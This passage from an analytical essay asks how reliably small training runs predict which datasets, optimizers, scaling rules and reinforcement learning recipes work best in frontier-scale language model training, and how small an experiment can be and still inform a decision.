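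These numbers depend on how different the candidates are. Most wrong choices will be between datasets that are nearly tied. Under the normal model with ρ = 0.81, the small run picks the better dataset 92% of the time when the measured difference is one standard deviation of all such differences, but only 63% of the time when it is a quarter of that. The 25 datasets range from an old, lightly filtered web crawl to some of the best public data, whereas a lab with a good dataset will mostly compare small changes to it. If the true differences were half as large and the errors stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.57 and the decision accuracy to 69%.

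The target scores are also noisy, which pushes the estimate the other way. On most of the tests, scores from repeated billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for some datasets. Averaging three seeds removes only part of this noise, so some of the 20% of calls counted as wrong may have been right. Because of the remaining noise, the correlation with the true gain is slightly above 0.81.

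### Why probabilities work when test scores do not

Changing how researchers score small models can matter as much as using a much larger run. On a multiple-choice test, a language model gives a probability to the text of each answer, and the usual score counts how often the correct answer gets the highest probability. Suppose a model trained on one dataset gives the correct answer a probability of 10%, a model trained on another gives it 20%, and both give a wrong answer 40%. Both models score zero on the question, even though the second is closer to getting it right. Averaging the probability of the correct answer over thousands of questions captures such differences and gives a steady signal.

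With this kind of measure, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. The benchmarks included MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and HumanEval and MBPP, two tests of writing code. Small models almost never write a working program, so choosing data by their ordinary coding scores was hardly better than chance.

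Magnusson and colleagues traced the improvement to the noise between repeated runs and the spread between datasets. A benchmark reliably separates two datasets only if the gap between their scores is larger than the noise. Using probabilities reduced the noise or widened the spread on many benchmarks.

Scoring the small models by the probability they gave to correct solutions failed on two maths benchmarks, where decisions stayed close to chance. Decisions became more than 80% accurate only when Magnusson and colleagues scored the large models by probability too. So the small runs could predict which large model would give correct solutions a higher probability, but not which would solve more problems. Ordinary scores also tended to become the better guide when the small runs used more than a tenth of the large models' compute.

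Where probabilities do work, they are a reason to run very small experiments. If a run with 0.01% of the target's compute already gets 80% of pairs right, a run with 2% uses 200 times as much compute and may add little. This resembles the earlier example where the smallest size was the best choice.

### Agreement across a 175-fold gap

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared models by their loss, or average error in predicting text, instead of their test scores. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured the loss on six collections of text. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million parameters, which used 175 times as much compute. (An appendix says the small models had 80 million parameters and the difference in compute was 85-fold, so the exact ratio is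 uncertain.) The correlation held on some tasks even when the small models' answers were no better than random guesses, which supports looking beyond right and wrong answers.

The correlation was weaker on two of the six collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. This was clearest for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large ones. On the other four collections, even the smallest models' results correlated well with those of the large models.

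The ten datasets were also very easy to tell apart. They included encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers, software documentation, and one dataset that an algorithm had assembled to make the model as bad as possible. When datasets differ this much, even a rough test will produce a high correlation.

Khaddaj and colleagues then tried a harder task, using small models to help choose individual documents for the large model from a big pool. Every small model they tried led to much better results than random selection. But the benefit began to drop once the small model used about a quarter of the large model's compute, whereas small models could still rank whole datasets with far less compute than that.

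*BLADE* (2026) reports a similar loss with a larger target model. A model with 1.1 billion parameters selected the tokens on which to continue training a model with 7 billion. The larger model then averaged 37.2% on a set of tests, compared with 32.3% for randomly selected tokens and 43.8% when it selected its own. The small model's selection achieved a bit over 40% of the improvement over random tokens that the larger model's own selection did. One possible reason is that the small model discards hard text as noise, although the larger model could have learned from it.

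### When the learning rate picks the winner

*DataDecide* used the same learning rate for all models of a given size, regardless of the training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* objects that real labs tune a large run to suit the data they have chosen. It argues that the best dataset is the one that performs best when each is trained with its own best settings, and that comparing datasets at a single shared setting can lead to the wrong choice.

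The researchers showed that a small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. They trained a model of 125 million parameters on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text, and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text. The original DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. They ran each comparison with three seeds.

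A single training step shows why the ranking can flip. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately:

−η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that helps on the held-out text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss undoes that progress when the step is long. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 8, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, the first dataset reduces the loss more, by 0.0096 compared with 0.0089. At η = 0.1, the second reduces it more, by 0.08 compared with 0.06.

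The proposed remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The η² term then almost disappears, and the ranking depends mainly on a. This makes the small models worse, but that doesn't matter because they are only used to rank the training data.

To test reduced learning rates, the researchers compared 23 datasets using large models tuned separately for each dataset, which took more than 20,000 training runs. They report Spearman correlations, which compare the datasets' ranks rather than their scores. Rankings from small models in three families had correlations below 0.75 with the large model's ranking at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 at the reduced rates. For a 125-million-parameter model and a one-billion-parameter target, the correlation was above 0.95 at a tiny learning rate.

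Under the normal model, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 means ranking about 78% of pairs correctly, 0.92 means about 88%, and 0.95 means about 90%. The lower learning rate therefore cut the share of pairs ranked incorrectly from at least 22% to at most 12%. It would also raise the expected gain from choosing a single winner by at least a fifth, without extra compute.

The converted figure for standard learning rates is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, even though the datasets and tests were different, so the two studies seem to agree roughly on how well ordinary small runs work. They differ on how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, and the learning-rate results suggest that a good part of it comes from poor settings rather than model size. However, the proof behind the remedy covers only random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. The experiments also stop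 at a billion parameters, and every model was trained on each piece of text only once.

### When good text runs out

A data mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each source. RegMix, a method for choosing a mixture, relies on mixtures keeping largely the same ranking as models grow, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). That ranking can change when training runs repeat their best text, which real runs often do because there isn't enough of it.

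Suppose a lab has 10 billion tokens of excellent text and plans a run of a trillion tokens. If the excellent text makes up 10% of the mixture, the model will train on all of it ten times. A proxy run of 10 billion tokens with the same 10% share uses only a billion excellent tokens, each once. Its results can't show any harm from repetition, so a lab that relies on them will tend to choose too large a share.

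*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies a mismatch in data repetition as a dominant source of error when small runs predict the best mixture. The experiments combined a limited amount of high-quality text, from Wikipedia or biomedical papers, with a large web crawl. The distortion from this mismatch grew as models got larger.

The lab in the example could give its proxy run only 100 million tokens of the excellent text, so that the small model also reads each one ten times. This would fix the problem if repetition affected models of every size equally, but it may not. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes through a limited set of Wikipedia-derived text than after 24. For a model with 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (the usual unit of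 loss). The ranking reversed when the model only slightly more than doubled in size, which is a clear case of scale mismatch. But the larger model did almost as well with 16 passes as with 24, so a lab could choose a number well below the best one and lose little.

### Predicting reasoning from models that cannot reason

Developers particularly want to know which data will improve a model's reasoning, but small models reason poorly. At a billion parameters, accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, even tended to fall as training continued. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called rBridge, which tests a small model on solutions written by a frontier model instead of having it solve the problems itself. It measures how probable the small model finds each token of a solution, giving more weight to tokens the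 frontier model was confident about.

The tests of rBridge used a small model with 1 billion parameters and large models with 13 billion and 32 billion. For each pair, a fitted curve predicted the large model's test score from the small model's rBridge score. On average over six benchmarks, the curves accounted for 87% of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's scores and 83% in the 32-billion-parameter model's. Curves based on the small model's own test scores accounted for about 30%. Leaving out the weights lowered rBridge's figures by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the written solutions.

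A target of 32 billion parameters is much closer to a real product than anything in *DataDecide*, but the experiment trained every model on the same mixture of text and varied only the amount, from 250 billion tokens to 3.75 trillion. Small and large models both improve with more text, so their scores will rise together if the measure for the small model is steady enough. This could help a lab decide whether to keep training, but it is much weaker evidence that the proxy can choose between two datasets.

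Koh and colleagues tested the choice of training data for target models of 7 billion parameters, but they compared only two datasets because each extra one required thousands of chip-hours. Their method picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks. One dataset was better on four of the five, so always picking it would have been right four times.

A proper ranking test of rBridge used the 25 datasets from *DataDecide* and a target model of 1.2 billion parameters. Using proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters, rBridge ordered 80.8% of dataset pairs correctly on two easier benchmarks. It matched the accuracy of the best alternative measure with at least 100 times less compute.

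*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by calculating 80 statistics from a model's predictions on an expert's solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. Its best measure ranked the same 25 datasets as well as ordinary test scores did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

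Patel and colleagues also found a weakness in rBridge. They used it to rank 18 finished models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on hard reasoning tests. Its rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.33 with the models' real performance, while a combination of their own statistics reached 0.81. They measured every model directly and used no small proxies, so this comparison doesn't test whether results transfer from small models to large ones. But it suggests that a measure that works well when only the training data changes may fail when the architecture and later stages of training change too.

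### How far these targets are from the frontier

All of these targets are far below frontier size. The midpoints of Epoch AI's assumed ranges for GPT-4.5 imply that roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP were used to train it, if the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 300,000 times less. Even the 32-billion-parameter model used a few hundred times less, and it was not part of any choice between datasets. None of these studies ranks more than two pretraining datasets at a target size above about 1.2 billion parameters.

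The tests from 2026 with larger targets concern narrower decisions. Apart from *BLADE*, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers fine-tuning, a later stage in which a finished model trains on a small set of examples. Researchers selected subsets of examples with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter one. The two models' rankings of the subsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.82, which would mean that the smaller model ordered about 81% of pairs correctly. This is one check on one family of models, and the larger model is less than five times the size of the smaller.

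Developers rely on small runs anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers chose data for midtraining, a stage after the main pretraining that uses many smaller, more specialised datasets. In each small proxy run, half of the text came from the mixture used in their previous large run and half came from a new source they were testing. Using so much text from the new source makes its effect easier to see. The proxy runs also helped them find faulty batches of text that made training unstable.

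The correlation of 0.81 may not carry over to an experiment at 2% of a frontier run. For a run like GPT-4.5, 2% is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute of the largest models in *DataDecide*. An experiment of that size should be a better guide than the 150-million-parameter models were if small runs mislead mainly because very small models behave oddly, and about as good if the errors depend mainly on the ratio of the proxy's compute to the target's. If a lab instead split the compute of one frontier run among ten thousand experiments, each would be about 30 times the size of *DataDecide*'s targets, but would have to predict across a 10,000-fold gap in compute instead of a 50-fold one.

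## When do small runs favour the wrong method?

Besides its training data, a lab has to choose methods such as the network's design, the reinforcement learning recipe and the optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Small runs can rank two methods in the opposite order from large runs if one method's gain grows with scale while the other's fades.

### Where two methods cross

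Suppose that method A gains g_A in a small run, and that this gain changes by r_A each time compute grows tenfold. Method B starts at g_B and changes by r_B. The two are equal after this many tenfold increases:

x = (g_A − g_B) / (r_B − r_A)

The top line is A's lead in the small run, and the bottom line is how fast B catches up.

For example, in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, A saves 6% of the training compute and B saves 3%. With each tenfold increase in compute, A's saving falls by one percentage point and B's rises by half a point, so the two are equal at 10²² FLOP. In a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, A saves nothing and B saves 6%.

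A lab could estimate the crossing point by comparing the methods at two small sizes, but small errors in the measured leads can change the estimate greatly. At 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, A's true lead is 3 points and then 1.5. If noise changes these to 3.5 and 1, the estimated crossing is at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If noise changes them to 2.5 and 2, it is at 10²⁵ FLOP. Spacing the runs more widely makes the estimate much more reliable. With runs at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, errors of the same size would keep the estimate between about 6 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP.

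Small runs can mislead even when the order of two methods doesn't reverse at larger sizes. A gain can shrink as runs get larger, so that the lab picks the right method but expects too much from it. A gain may also not show up in small runs, so the lab drops a method that would have helped at full size.

### Optimizers that lose their lead

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts each parameter separately. Newer matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, treat the parameters in each layer as a grid and account for how they relate to each other. Supporters of these optimizers have claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

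*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined each alternative's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the alternative used.

The researchers spent most of their effort on tuning. In six settings with smaller models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. In six more settings, they re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted with scale. Full tuning of every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best values from the trend at smaller scales. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full sweep, and the predicted values gave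 a loss within 0.003 of the best.

No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Even the 1.1 figure may overstate their advantage, because each step of a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10% more computation. On ten standard tests, the 1.2-billion-parameter models trained longest with Muon and AdamW had almost the same average score (67.0% and 67.2%).

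Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict the loss from the model size and the number of tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the curves for Muon and AdamW cross at just over 5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, Muon's predicted loss is about 0.002 higher than AdamW's. The curves typically miss the measured losses by 0.003 to 0.005, so the predicted reversal could easily be an error in the fit.

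The matrix-based optimizers' advantage shrank with more parameters but grew with more text per parameter. Muon was the best of them at up to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at 160. A proxy run that uses less text per parameter than the frontier run could therefore favour the wrong optimizer even if model size made no difference. Stopping a run early is also risky, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. For choosing training data, however, *DataDecide* found that part of a larger run was about as informative as a full run of a smaller model.

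Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and reached a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, their largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS did best, and neither is matrix-based. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step, explains much of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, which give noisier steps, and AdEMAMix and MARS both average out noise. Small experiments often use small batches, so they may favour optimizers that do this. Training length also mattered. At 124 million parameters, many optimizers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and a version of Muon when training continued.

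The shrinking advantage may be partly a tuning problem. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay according to the width of the network. They found that Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew. Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can be equivalent to a 40% difference in compute. Wen and colleagues took Muon's settings at 1.2 billion parameters from the trend without a full sweep to check them, so the settings may not have been the best.

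For very large models, the main evidence is that developers have used Muon successfully. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, trained it with a version of Muon. This shows that the optimizer works at that size, but measuring its speed-up over AdamW would have required training a second model of the same size. The best measurements put the speed-up between 1.1 and 1.4 times for models of about a billion parameters, and don't show whether it persists in frontier runs.

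### How small runs gave the wrong advice on model size

Small runs most famously misled researchers about how to divide compute between parameters and data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule instead increases both by a factor of about 3.2.

If the two rules agree at some small size, a lab could follow either one there with little harm. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the older rule recommends a model about five times as large as the newer one does, trained on about a fifth as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much extra compute the older rule requires, assuming the newer rule is correct. The two are about equally efficient within the range of sizes that Kaplan and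 colleagues tested, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a large compute budget for 2023, a lab using the older rule needs about 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The real waste may have been smaller, since it is unclear how many developers followed the older rule closely.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work, including a 2024 paper by Porian and colleagues, traced the error to the small size of the models and two choices. First, Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their parameter count. These parameters form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table has 25.6 million parameters, which can be more than half of a small model. In a model with 100 billion parameters, the table is usually less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they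 are, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it really does.

The other choice was a warm-up of fixed length. Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. A fixed warm-up can take up much of a short run but takes up little of a long one. When compute is scarce, larger models get the fewest training steps, so a long warm-up hurts them most and makes smaller models look better than they should. This effect shrinks as budgets grow, which again makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

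### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the major improvements in language models since 2012 would have been visible in small experiments. They measured each improvement by how many times less compute a model needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They trained versions with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced. Their reported growth rates imply that the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

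Small runs would have measured most other improvements fairly. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer, for example, made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size tested. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gave a prediction that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. A lab that combines several winning ideas may therefore gain less than their separate results suggest.

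An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. When they extended their trends to 2023 compute budgets, the gain rose to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the corrected balance between parameters and data.

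These large figures depend on extending trends from tiny models across several orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also put far more effort into scaling Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

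A lab running small experiments would still have discovered the Transformer, since it was about eight times as efficient even in the smallest comparison, but the lab would have underestimated the gain. Gundlach and colleagues say that some methods might reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale, but they did not find one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms improve a model only if it has enough training compute to make use of them. If that were literally true, every new algorithm that needed more compute than a small run provides would look worthless in that run.

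### Reinforcement learning methods that lead early

In reinforcement learning, a trial can mislead even if it uses the full-size model, because it may end too soon. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how different recipes improve with training. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. The pass rate, or share of attempts that were correct on problems kept out of training, followed an S-shaped curve:

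pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (h_mid/h)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before training, h is the chip-hours used so far, and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches. h_mid is the point in chip-hours where half of the possible improvement has happened, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 1,000 chip-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 chip-hours to get halfway.

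| Chip-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 50,000 | 49% | 58% |

A lab that stopped both trials at 1,000 hours would choose the first recipe, and lose nine percentage points in the long run.

Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. They also found that smaller batches could look better at first, but larger ones overtook them. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the number of times a model attempts each problem before an update. Runs with few attempts per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more attempts kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts grew with the compute budget, up to a limit that depended on the model and the problems.

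A fitted curve can sometimes predict a reversal that a single comparison at a small size would miss. In many of their tests, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 8,000. They also predicted the second half of a 100,000 chip-hour run from the first half. But these forecasts extend a run by only about a factor of two, and they worked best for recipes that train stably. The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, because including them made the predictions less reliable. The 1,000-hour trials in the example above would therefore have been too short to provide any data for the fit.

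In the same study, using more precise numbers in the network's final layer raised the ceiling of a basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this fix from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so a lab might have dropped it to keep the code simple. But the fix did improve training in a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. Scout also has a different design, so size may not be the only reason.

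### How each failure affects the number of experiments

If every method's gain shrinks by the same fraction between small and frontier size, the ranking stays the same and the transfer correlation ρ(s) does not fall. The lab should keep running many small experiments. It only needs to expect smaller gains at frontier size and check that they justify the effort of adopting the method. For example, an optimizer 1.4 times as fast as AdamW cuts the tokens needed by 29%, but one 1.1 times as fast cuts them by only 9%.

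Reversals do lower the correlation, because they happen when different methods' gains change at different rates. Let β be the standard deviation of those rates across ideas, measured per tenfold increase in compute, and let L be the number of tenfold increases between the small run and the frontier run. If there is no noise, and the rates are normally distributed and unrelated to the ideas' true gains, then:

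ρ(s) = 1 / √(1 + (L × β/τ)²)

As before, τ is the standard deviation of the true gains. With a budget of one frontier run and one winner to choose, the expected gains are:

| β/τ | 0.01% of a frontier run | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.01 τ | 2.78 τ | 2.33 τ | 1.51 τ | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.72 τ | 1.80 τ | 1.77 τ | 1.38 τ | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.93 τ | 1.02 τ | 1.12 τ | 1.09 τ | 1% |
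| 2 | 0.48 τ | 0.53 τ | 0.61 τ | 0.69 τ | 10% |

Many small experiments remain a good choice unless the rates vary widely. The studies above cover too few methods to estimate β/τ, but they suggest it differs between types of decision. Routine refinements to a Transformer seem to belong near the top of the table, while entirely new network designs may belong further down.

Mismatch of this kind inflates a winner's measured lead much as noise does, because ideas whose gains shrink at larger sizes look unusually good in small runs. If ρ is 0.7, about half of the winner's measured lead over the average idea disappears at frontier size. Some of the new optimizers may have become popular because their leads in small runs were inflated in this way.

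Gains that don't show up in small runs are harder to deal with, because the correlation between small and frontier results can stay high while the lab misses the most valuable idea. Suppose a lab has a thousand ideas, and small runs measure 999 of them perfectly. The last one would gain 10τ in a frontier run but shows no effect in a small one. The correlation across all thousand is still about 0.95, and the lab picks an idea worth about 3.2τ. Testing ten thousand more ideas at the same small size would raise that to only about 3.9τ if they were all like the first 999. To find the best idea, the lab would have to test it in a larger run despite its poor result in the small one.

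## How small can an experiment be and still be informative?

When an idea shows no effect in a small run, the idea may be bad or the run may be too small to show the effect. To tell which, a lab needs to know how small its experiments can be and still be informative. That depends on what the lab wants from them. An experiment can predict better than guessing and still be a poor use of compute, or give evidence too weak to act on.

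### Three kinds of minimum

To be informative at all, an experiment must be large enough that its results identify the better of two options more than half the time, which means the transfer correlation ρ(s) is above zero.

A lab gets the most from its budget at the experiment size s where ρ(s) × m(C/s) peaks. Below that size, it can test more ideas, but not enough to make up for the loss of reliability.

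A lab may also ask how large an experiment must be for its result to change a decision. This depends on how sceptical the lab is to begin with. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the average idea makes the frontier run worse by τ. If an idea measures z standard deviations above average, its expected gain is:

−τ + ρ × τ × z

This is positive only if z is greater than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, an idea would have to look more than ten standard deviations better than average, which never happens in practice. Such a test picks the better of two ideas 53% of the time, which is better than chance, but no plausible result would lead the lab to adopt an idea.

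The correlations from the original four-size example, with a budget of one frontier run, show how the three minimums differ.

| Experiment size | Assumed ρ | Decision accuracy | Expected gain from one winner | Tests that would justify adopting a doubtful idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.30 | 60% | 1.16 τ | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 67% | 1.62 τ | 1 in 44 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 75% | 1.76 τ | 1 in 13 |
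| 10% | 0.85 | 82% | 1.31 τ | 1 in 8 |

Experiments of every size in the table beat chance, but the budget yields the largest expected gain at 1%. (The expected gains assume that the average idea is neutral, while the last column assumes that it is harmful.) At 0.01%, a lab with ten thousand doubtful ideas would still find about four worth adopting, but a lab testing just one such idea would almost certainly learn nothing it could act on. If the lab had no doubts about the idea beforehand, any positive result would be enough to justify adopting it, so even an experiment that barely beat chance could change its decision.

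### When reliability jumps at a threshold

In that example the correlation rises gradually with size. Suppose instead that it is zero below 0.1% of a frontier run and 0.8 at every size from there up. With a budget of one frontier run, experiments at 0.05% have no expected gain, however many the lab runs. The expected gain is highest at 0.1%, the smallest informative size, where it is 2.59τ. Larger experiments are no more reliable, and the lab can test fewer ideas with them, so the gain falls to 2.43τ at 0.2% and 2.01τ at 1%.

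Real thresholds are probably less abrupt, but a steep slope has the same effect. Larger experiments are worthwhile only while each extra 1% of size raises the correlation by more than roughly 0.09%. The correlation rises much faster than that on the slope and much more slowly on the plateau above it, so the best size is near the top of the slope. A larger budget hardly changes this. With a budget of ten frontier runs, the lab should still run experiments at 0.1% of the size of a frontier run and test ten thousand ideas.

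A threshold also increases the loss from running experiments that are too small. Experiments ten times too large lose 23% of the best achievable gain, close to the loss in the four-size example, but experiments even slightly too small lose all of it. A lab that is unsure where the threshold lies should therefore favor larger experiments. If it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, it can expect 1.30τ from experiments at 0.1% and 2.01τ from experiments at 1%. It should choose 0.1% only if it is more than about 77% sure that the threshold is that low.

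### Thresholds in benchmark scores

Only some of the tests in *DataDecide* have thresholds like this. Magnusson and colleagues measured how much compute a small run needed to predict the better dataset on each of their ten multiple-choice tests. On three of them, ordinary scores were useless until compute passed a certain level, after which decision accuracy rose steadily with every tenfold increase. These were HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

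ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with about five orders of magnitude less compute than a target run. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was at the other extreme, and decisions about it beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the target models.

A threshold can arise because a small model may do no better than guessing. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions with four options each will score 25% on average, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. If a small model is still guessing after training on either of two datasets, the difference between its scores is luck. Once one dataset lifts the model above guessing, a real gap appears and can grow. The average over all ten tests rose fairly steadily with compute, probably because the easier tests gave some signal before the harder ones did.

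Part of the threshold can come from the scoring. Very small runs could predict results on some benchmarks, including HellaSwag, when scored by the probability of the correct answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers, including the wrong ones, often worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much text about the test's subject the model was trained on.

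A lab should try a finer measure, such as probabilities, before it pays for larger runs, although this won't always help. Using probabilities led to better decisions at small sizes on five of the ten tests. As compute grew, all the measures improved at about the same rate on the other five.

### How small a model can be when the measure is loss

Every language model has a loss, even one that can only guess on tests, so experiments that measure loss might work with much smaller models. Lourie and colleagues examined this with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, each size about twice the one before. They wanted to know whether the smallest models follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

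loss = E + A/N^x + B/D^y

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 34 million parameters, then tested its predictions on larger ones.

At each size, the researchers trained many models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept the best results. The main search varied seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and batch size, and covered more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

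The number of combinations made the biggest difference. With 4 per model size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. With 64 the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly. It was accurate only with 256. After the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a unit of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

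Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without it.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rare. As noted earlier, 7.9% of combinations at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. To be 95% sure of finding at least one of these, a lab would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The 0.1 threshold is loose, since it is more than twenty times the typical error of the fitted law.

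The number of tries needed for a more exact result depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. Near the best settings, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them, so getting within a gap g of the best loss means landing within a distance proportional to √g. If γ hyperparameters matter, the share of settings that close is proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of M random tries will then typically miss the best loss by an amount proportional to:

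M^(−2/γ)

Lourie and colleagues found that γ, which they call the effective number of hyperparameters, falls towards one as models grow. In their calculations they use two for small models and one for larger ones. By their formula, which ignores run-to-run noise, a search that takes 100 runs when two hyperparameters matter takes about 14 when one does and almost 860 when three do.

### What tuning adds to the cost

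If an idea changes which settings work best, a single run is not a complete experiment. The lab has to tune the model with the idea before it can compare it fairly with the old version. In the budget equation n × s = C, the experiment size should then be:

s = compute of one run × number of runs needed for tuning

The cost ratios that Lourie and colleagues give show how cheap small runs are when parameters and data grow together.

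| Parameters | Runs for the cost of one run at 1 billion | Cost of 256 runs, in runs at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 1/256 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 1/4 |
| 134 million | 64 | 4 |

A tuned experiment with 256 runs at 4 million parameters takes as much compute as one run at 67 million. If the old version also needs tuning, the comparison takes twice as much, though the lab can reuse the old version's results when testing later ideas.

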